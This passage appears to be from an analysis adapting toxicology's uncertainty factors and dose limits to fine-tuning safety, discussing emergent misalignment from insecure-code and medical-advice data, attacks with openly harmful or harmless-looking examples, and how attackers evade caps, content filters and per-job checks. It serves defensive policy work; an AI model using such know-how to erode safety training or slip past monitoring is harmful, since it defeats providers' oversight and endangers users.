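An experiment gives a point of departure for the models and data tested, but a limit also has to cover untested ones. Toxicologists allow for this by dividing the point of departure by uncertainty factors, which most often multiply to 100. Lehman and Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed that figure for food in the 1950s. Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp (2013), who trace its history in *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment*, call the choice arbitrary. Regulators at first expected the 100 to cover differences between species, differences between people, and the chance of chemicals in food strengthening each other's effects. They later dropped the third purpose and explained the same 100 as two factors of 10, one for each remaining purpose.

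### The standard factors

EFSA revised its advice in October 2026. Bennekou, Allende and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors*, keep the 100 and divide each 10 into two parts:

| Difference | How the body absorbs and clears the chemical | How strongly the chemical then acts | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals to people | 4.0 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Person to person | 3.16 | 3.16 | 10 |

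This division lets assessors replace part of a default with a measurement. If rats and people clear a chemical at the same rate, the factor of 4.0 becomes 1 and the total falls from 100 to 25. Measurements can also raise the total. Martin and colleagues cite an estimate that protecting people with a slow form of one liver enzyme would require a factor of 52 instead of one of the 3.16 factors.

Assessors add further factors for gaps in the experiments. When a 90-day study is used in place of a lifetime one, EFSA recommends a factor of 2, whereas EPA used 10 in its rat example. EFSA based its factor on comparisons of many substances, in which the NOAEL from a 90-day study was typically only about 1 to 2.5 times the NOAEL from a longer one.

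If a study has no NOAEL, EFSA prefers to fit a benchmark dose. Where that isn't possible, it divides the LOAEL by the ratio between successive doses, so a study with doses of 5, 15 and 45 mg gets a factor of 3. EFSA advises against this step if the lowest dose already produced the maximum response, because the data then don't show how far below that dose harm still occurs. For other gaps, such as a missing reproduction study, EFSA sets no default factor and leaves the choice to expert judgement.

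### Whether the factors are arbitrary or too cautious

The history partly supports critics who call the factors arbitrary. The toxicologist Andrew Renwick, who first proposed splitting the two factors of 10, wrote that he had chosen parts that multiplied to 100 so that regulators would not have to re-evaluate every chemical. *The Future of Uncertainty Factors With In Vitro Studies Using Human Cells* replies that an educated person doesn't demand exactness where only an approximation is possible. That is a fair reason to use a round number, but it doesn't show that the number should be 100.

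Other critics argue that if each factor is a worst case, multiplying them is far too cautious, because the worst cases rarely occur together. An early proposal, described in *Application of probabilistic methods to address variability and uncertainty in estimating risks*, treats 10 as the 95th percentile of a skewed distribution whose median is about 3. In an illustrative calculation with independent factors, the 95th percentile of the product is about 51 for two factors and about 230 for three, whereas multiplying three factors of 10 gives 1,000.

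Martin and colleagues answer that the factors were never worst cases. Using the analysis they consider best founded, they calculate that a factor of 100 would be too small for 15–20% of chemicals when assessors extrapolate from rats. In other analyses, the share ranges from under 5% to nearly 40%, depending mainly on the distributions chosen. An effect as large as 25% can also go undetected at a NOAEL, so assessors may be dividing a dose that already does harm.

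The evidence gives no strong reason to think that a factor of 100 is generally too strict. Bennekou and colleagues want an international group of experts to review it. For fine-tuning, nobody has collected comparable data on hundreds of models and datasets, so a factor of 10 borrowed from toxicology has even less evidence to support it.

### The probabilistic method

The World Health Organization (WHO) offers an alternative in its *Guidance Document on Evaluating and Expressing Uncertainty in Hazard Characterization* (2017). Assessors replace each fixed factor with a probability distribution and combine the distributions. Chiu and Slob (2015), who developed the method alongside the WHO project, set it out in *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dose–Response Assessment of Human Health Effects*. A regulator first makes three choices: the size of effect to prevent, the share of people who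 may still experience it, and the degree of confidence required. The calculation is then

human dose = animal dose × body-size adjustment × human variability / (species differences × other gaps).

The human variability term is the dose that affects a sensitive person divided by the dose that affects a typical one, so it is less than 1. Each term is uncertain, so the result is a range of doses. In Chiu and Slob's examples, the top of the 90% range was 40 to 60 times the bottom. A regulator who wants 95% confidence uses the bottom of the range as the limit.

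The WHO's probabilistic method can give a stricter limit than fixed uncertainty factors. *Integration of mechanistic and repeat dose toxicity data*, an assessment of the industrial chemical HFPO-DA, gives a limit of 0.001 mg per kg per day with fixed factors and 0.0005 with the WHO method. The EPA has not yet made the probabilistic method part of its rules.

### Factors for fine-tuning

Most of the toxicologists' factors have a rough equivalent in fine-tuning. The first three ratios below are illustrative and calculated from the last safe steps Schreiber and Goldstein reported, and the fourth comes from the 2023 experiments with openly harmful examples.

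| In toxicology | In fine-tuning | Observed ratio of doses |
|---|---|---|
| Animals to people | Tested model to untested model | 4.5 (step 8 to step 36) |
| Person to person | Tested data to untested data | 2.7 to 32, and no safe step for one model |
| Animal to animal within a study | One training run to another | 1 to 2 |
| LOAEL to NOAEL | LOAEL to NOAEL | 5 (10 examples to 50) |

The ratios for data compare the same model's last safe step when fine-tuned on insecure code and on reckless medical advice. The last safe step fell from 8 with code to 3 with medical advice for DeepSeek-V3.1, and from 32 to 1 for Qwen3-30B-Base. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base was safe until step 36 in one run with code but had no safe checkpoint with medical advice, so no finite factor would have covered the difference.

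Chiu and Slob distinguish uncertainty, which more data can reduce, from variability, which more data can only describe. If the model being offered has itself been tested, the limit no longer needs an allowance for untested models, but it still needs one for untested fine-tuning data.

### A limit for openly harmful data

The lowest dose in the 2023 experiments was ten openly harmful examples, which is a LOAEL. Suppose that an assessor divides it by 10 for the missing NOAEL, 10 for untested models and 10 for untested data. The limit is then

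10 / (10 × 10 × 10) = 0.01 of an example.

A training file can't contain a hundredth of an example, so the limit amounts to a ban on openly harmful data. The exact uncertainty factors hardly matter, since any combined factor above 10 puts the limit below one example.

EFSA's current guidance would not support even this calculation for GPT-3.5, because ten examples already produced close to the maximum response. The calculation is slightly easier to justify for Llama-2, whose harmful-response rate was still rising between 10 and 50 examples. Dividing ten by that fivefold spacing gives an estimated NOAEL of two examples, but the harm at ten was so large that two could easily be harmful as well. A provider would do better to justify the ban by the harm at ten examples than by a precise-looking limit of 0.01. The provider would also have to screen the content of files to enforce the ban.

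### A limit for narrowly flawed data

Schreiber and Goldstein's insecure-code experiment gives a less extreme result. The earliest last safe step for alignment was step 8 in DeepSeek-V3.1, or 1,024 examples. The limit depends on the choice of factors:

| Factors | Calculation | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicology's defaults | 1,024 / (10 × 10) | About 10 examples |
| Spreads between models and between seeds | 1,024 / (4.5 × 2) | About 114 examples |
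| The same spreads, plus a factor of 8 for data | 1,024 / (4.5 × 2 × 8) | About 14 examples |

The factor of 8 in the last row is the earliest safe step for code divided by the earliest for medical advice.

A limit of 10 examples would rule out most useful fine-tuning, because OpenAI accepts no smaller file and reports improvements with 50 to 100 examples. A limit of 114 is above that range, but the 1,024 examples came from a single pass through the data, so each repeat of an example counts toward the limit. A customer who trained on 50 examples for three epochs would process 150 and exceed it.

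The limit of 114 examples also means little unless the batch size and learning rate stay as they were in the experiment. That many examples is less than one step in batches of 128 but 28 steps in batches of four, more than three times as many as DeepSeek-V3.1 had taken at its last safe checkpoint. If the provider divided the number of steps by 9 instead of the number of examples, the limit would be 0.9 of a step.

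The spreads may also be too small. The ratio of 2 between seeds comes from one model, and two runs seldom show the full range. The factor of 4.5 covers only models that became misaligned. A provider's main worry is that a new model will be more sensitive than DeepSeek-V3.1, which is plausible because misalignment increased with model size (a correlation of 0.67 across 13 models). The limit also depends on which harm is measured. One model's truthfulness was last safe at step 3, or 384 examples, and dividing that by the same factor of 9 gives a limit of about 43 examples.

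Even a well-founded limit would be too broad if it applied to every file. The experiment measured harm from insecure code, so such a limit would restrict a customer with 5,000 sound examples because of a flaw in someone else's data.

### The same limit with probabilities

A provider could use the WHO method to set a limit for ordinary customers. It might require 95% confidence that no more than 1% of jobs would raise the harmful-response rate by over 5 percentage points. The inputs below are invented for illustration, except for the 4.5 used in the range for untested models, which comes from the insecure-code experiment.

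| Input | Middle estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark dose for typical data on the tested model | 1,000 examples | 500 to 2,000 |
| Sensitivity of an untested model, relative to the tested one | 1 | 0.22 to 4.5 |
| Potency of the 1-in-100 file, relative to typical data | 9.5 | 3 to 30 |

The middle estimates give a limit of 1,000 / 9.5, or about 105 examples. If the inputs are independent and follow log-normal distributions, their ranges combine as

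√((ln 2)² + (ln 4.5)² + (ln 3.16)²) = 2.02.

The combined uncertainty is a factor of about 7.5 in each direction, so the 90% range is 14 to 790 examples, and the limit is the lower end, 14. Multiplying the three worst cases would have given a limit of 1,000 / (2 × 4.5 × 30), or about 4 examples.

Testing the model on offer would be the most helpful experiment, because it would remove the second row and raise the limit from 14 to about 27 without changing the level of protection. The limit would still depend heavily on the potency of the 1-in-100 file, which a provider could estimate only by measuring a large sample of its customers' data.

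### The adversary objection

Uncertainty factors are based on the assumption that nobody chooses the worst case on purpose. If a limit protects against 99% of ordinary files, the remaining 1% is, in Chiu and Slob's terms, a share of a population. The limit does not give the same protection against an attacker, who will look for the most potent data available instead of drawing a file at random from that population.

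Experiments with Llama-2-7b-Chat show how large the gap is. As a rough illustration, straight lines from zero through the published results give these doses for a rise of 10 percentage points, all with five epochs of training:

| Data | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| Random Alpaca examples | About 80 |
| Alpaca examples chosen for their resemblance to harmful data | About 14 |
| Openly harmful examples | About 2 |

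Dividing the first figure by 10 gives a cap of eight examples, which is below OpenAI's minimum. But on the same straight line, eight openly harmful examples would still raise the harmful-response rate by about 40 percentage points. Lowering the cap would therefore block every other customer before it stopped the attacker.

A safety limit can be useful against accidental damage even if it doesn't stop deliberate attacks. A limit on pesticide in food, for example, is useful even though it doesn't protect anyone from a poisoner. However, a model provider has to deal with attackers as well as accidents.

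A more ambitious approach is to combine the cap with a content filter. The most damage an attacker could do is then roughly the cap multiplied by the highest potency of any data that pass the filter. But harmless-looking data can be very potent, as the ten obedience examples in the 2023 experiments were. To set the cap, a provider would have to hire people to search for the most damaging files that its filter accepts, and use the worst result as the point of departure. Outside attackers may search harder, and no existing data show how large an allowance to make for this.

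Given this objection, a provider can't justifiably claim that a dose limit keeps attackers out. Limits are still defensible for ordinary customers, provided that the provider describes them as limits for those customers and relies on other controls against deliberate misuse.

### What a service could set

A provider has several kinds of limit to choose from, and they differ in what they require and whom they affect.

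| Limit | What the provider must measure | Whom it stops | Cost to honest customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on examples, steps or learning rate | Harm at every dose up to the cap, for each model and training method | People who overtrain by accident | Large or difficult tasks may be impossible |
| Potency-weighted cap | A potency score for each example | People with unusually damaging data, and careless attackers | Some innocent files get a small allowance |
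| Stopping at a tested checkpoint | Safety several times during each run | Anyone whose damage the test detects | Slower jobs and sometimes a half-learned task |
| Pass mark on the finished model | Safety before and after training | Anyone whose damage the test detects | A blocked model after paying for training |
| Cumulative limit | Total dose, or total safety loss, since the original model | People who divide training into small jobs | Regular updates use up the allowance |
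| Wider allowance for vetted customers | Identity, purpose and usual data | Strangers, who keep the stricter limit | Delay and paperwork, especially for small firms |

Simple caps are easy to explain and enforce, but a customer can get around a cap by raising a setting it doesn't cover. Capping the learning rate would probably interfere least with fine-tuning, judging by how well GPT-4o learned the insecure-code task at a much lower rate, though other tasks may need larger changes to the weights.

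A potency-weighted cap limits the total potency of the examples in each file. If a typical example counts as one unit, a cap of 1,000 units would allow a customer 1,000 typical examples or about 62 examples with 16 times the typical potency. The Committee on Toxicity notes that benchmark doses can provide relative potencies for chemicals, because each one corresponds to the same size of effect. The scores available for training data only rank examples, so a provider would first have to run experiments to convert ranks into doses. Customers might also find the results baffling, since damaging examples can look harmless. An attacker who learned how the scoring worked could write damaging examples that scored low.

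Stopping at a tested checkpoint adapts the dose to the customer's data and model, which removes two of the largest uncertainty factors. Schreiber and Goldstein recommend that providers give customers access to checkpoints and automatically monitor for misalignment during training. A cautious provider would stop at the first checkpoint that failed, because a damaged model could pass a later test by chance. Stopping early means the customer loses whatever part of the task the model hasn't learned when the harm appears. By that point, the model had learned most of the task for insecure code but less than half for medical advice.

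A pass mark on the finished model needs fewer tests and leaves customers free to choose their own settings. It also works however potent the data are, which makes it more useful against attackers than a cap. Like checkpoint testing, it can miss a backdoor. Customers pay for failed jobs, but a provider could reduce that cost by testing a short trial run first.

Either test also needs a cumulative limit. If the provider compares each new version only with the previous one, a customer who fine-tunes the same model repeatedly can pass every time while small losses add up. On the illustrative fourth-power curve used earlier, four successive jobs of ten steps would add about 0.06, 0.9, 4 and 11 percentage points. Schreiber and Goldstein ran into this problem in practice when they divided GPT-4o's training data into successive jobs to find where misalignment began. Small portions produced no measurable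 change, while large ones overshot the point they were looking for.

The provider should compare every version with the original model and attach the running total to the model rather than to the customer's account. A customer would then gain nothing by opening a new account, because starting again from the original model also removes the earlier damage. An honest customer who reached the limit could also start again from the original model and retrain on all the data at once, if the combined dose was within the limit.

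Vetting helps most with misuse. A provider might let a known hospital or security firm train on material that its content filter would normally reject. But a trustworthy customer's data can still weaken refusal by accident, so vetting alone doesn't justify a larger dose. A pilot study would justify one. For example, if tests with the hospital's own data, on the model it planned to use, gave a BMDL of 1,000 examples, the provider could drop both factors of 10 and keep only a factor of 2 for differences between runs. The hospital's limit would then be 500 examples, instead of the 10 that the default factors would allow.
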